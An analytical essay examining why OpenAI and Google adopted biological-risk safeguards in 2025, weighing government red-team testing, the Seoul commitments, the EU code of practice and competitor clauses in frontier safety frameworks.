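OpenAI gave CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute early access to prototypes of ChatGPT Agent's protections. The testers attacked the model and its monitors using biological queries that OpenAI had supplied. These tests could show OpenAI whether its safeguards worked, but not how dangerous the model would be without them. The tests therefore better explain how strong the safeguards were at launch than why OpenAI chose the High label. They may still have made the label easier to choose, since OpenAI had to believe its safeguards were good enough before it could release a High model.

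The UK institute had also tested Anthropic's classifiers, so it could have carried practical knowledge from one company to the other.

Google, by contrast, said that a "small set of specialist independent groups" tested Deep Think for CBRN risk using their own methods, but it did not name them or mention a government institute. Some of the outside experts on Google's own red team could also have advised Anthropic or OpenAI, but Google did not report that any government tester told it to add safeguards.

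In June, OpenAI announced that it would host a biodefence summit in July for government researchers and non-profit groups, and said it wanted deeper partnerships with the US and its allies. Launching a powerful research agent with weak biological safeguards after that meeting would have been awkward. This is speculative, but that sort of pressure affects timing, and a company would not mention it in a system card. It would have been specific to OpenAI, so it would not explain Google's decision.

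### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit of governments in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define the point at which a severe risk from their models would become intolerable, to explain how they would stay below it, and not to develop or release a model if they could not. They also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

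That deadline had a visible effect. Google published the second version of its framework on 4 February, and xAI published its draft the same month. The Frontier Model Forum links its members' published plans for safeguards to the Seoul commitments. This pattern is what we would expect if the companies were responding to the same outside event.

The Seoul commitments set no deadline that required companies to add safeguards in the summer of 2025. Each company chose its own threshold and decided when a model had reached it, and the commitments included no guidance on models that might have crossed it. They help explain why OpenAI and Google had rules to apply, and they make it more likely that both would eventually have acted without Anthropic's example.

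Signing was also not enough to make a company act. xAI signed but finished its framework three months after its own deadline. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed too but was not on METR's December 2025 list of companies with published policies.

### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models. Signatories must always assess CBRN risk, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and add safeguards if a model exceeds that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

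The release dates make the EU's code look like an important pressure. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent a week after the code was published. Google released Deep Think the day before the legal duties began, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after they began.

But the duties put little immediate pressure on the companies. The law gave models already on the market until August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission was not due to start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Google was therefore not legally required to finish Deep Think's safeguards by 1 August. OpenAI had been running an early version of its monitors since April, so it could not have built them in the week after 10 July.

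The code could have had an earlier effect, because the EU had been publishing drafts since November 2024. AI companies took part in the consultation, and those following it would have known that the code's list of risks would include CBRN. A company planning its summer releases could reasonably have decided to build protections that it would soon need anyway. This is probably the best argument that European law contributed, and it applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI and Google.

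However, neither OpenAI nor Google gave the code as a reason. OpenAI's June post and July system card do not mention it, and neither does Google's August model card. This omission is more informative than their failure to mention Anthropic, because crediting a competitor would have been embarrassing, while saying that a safeguard also met European rules would have been easy and might have pleased regulators.

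The code seems to have influenced Google more visibly later. On 22 September, Google published the third version of its framework, which added harmful manipulation as a category of risk, along with "risk acceptance criteria", "post-market monitoring" and a reference to managing "systemic risk". All of these match the language or subject matter of the European rules, and none appears in the main text of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published in February. This apparent influence is easy to see, but it appears in a document about procedure, published seven weeks after Google's decision on Deep Think.

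OpenAI addressed the law in a separate document published later, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices match the EU code and a Californian law on advanced AI. OpenAI says there that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks and can go beyond what the law requires. A company would naturally prefer to present its safety work as its own idea, but OpenAI did designate ChatGPT Agent under the Preparedness Framework, using a threshold it had published three months before the final EU code.

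### Rules about what rivals do

Pressure can also come from competitors, and all three companies had rules requiring them to pay attention to one another's safeguards. In the best-known rule, from *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported that this statement drew criticism when it came out in April 2025.

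The full rule is narrower than that summary. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a competitor has released such a system. It can then lower its own safeguards only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI announced no such change when it released ChatGPT Agent, so it presumably did not use the rule.

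Under the same framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. If Anthropic had released Opus 4 with weak protections, OpenAI could have argued that ChatGPT Agent would add little danger because a novice who wanted help with a weapon could already get it from Claude. Activating ASL-3 made that argument harder to use, whether or not anyone at OpenAI admired Anthropic or wanted to copy it. Strictly speaking, though, the rule covers only models that have crossed a threshold, and Opus 4 may not have done so.

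Google's February framework contains a similar idea about protecting model weights from theft. Google DeepMind wrote that it might change its recommended security levels if a model was no more capable than others already widely available that had not caused severe harm. It also thought its recommendations would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field followed them. In September Google extended this kind of comparison with other models to its safeguards against misuse.

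The reasoning behind Google's remark is that an attacker will look for the least protected model. As a made-up example, suppose four companies, including Google and Anthropic, have equally dangerous models, and Google thinks each of its three rivals has a 50% chance of protecting its model well. Google's own safeguards then make a difference only if all three rivals protect their models well, which has a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%. If Anthropic's decision makes it certain to protect its model well, the probability rises to 0.5², or 25%, which doubles the value of Google's safeguards.

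By the same calculation, this probably wasn't Google's main reason. If even one rival leaves an equally dangerous model unprotected, Google's safeguards have no value, whatever Anthropic does. By August 2025, xAI's Grok 4, which was about as capable in biology as other leading models, was available with weak filters. Google added its safeguards anyway. It may have thought that attackers would not always find the weakest model, or it may have cared more about being blamed for an attack than about whether the attacker could have used Grok.
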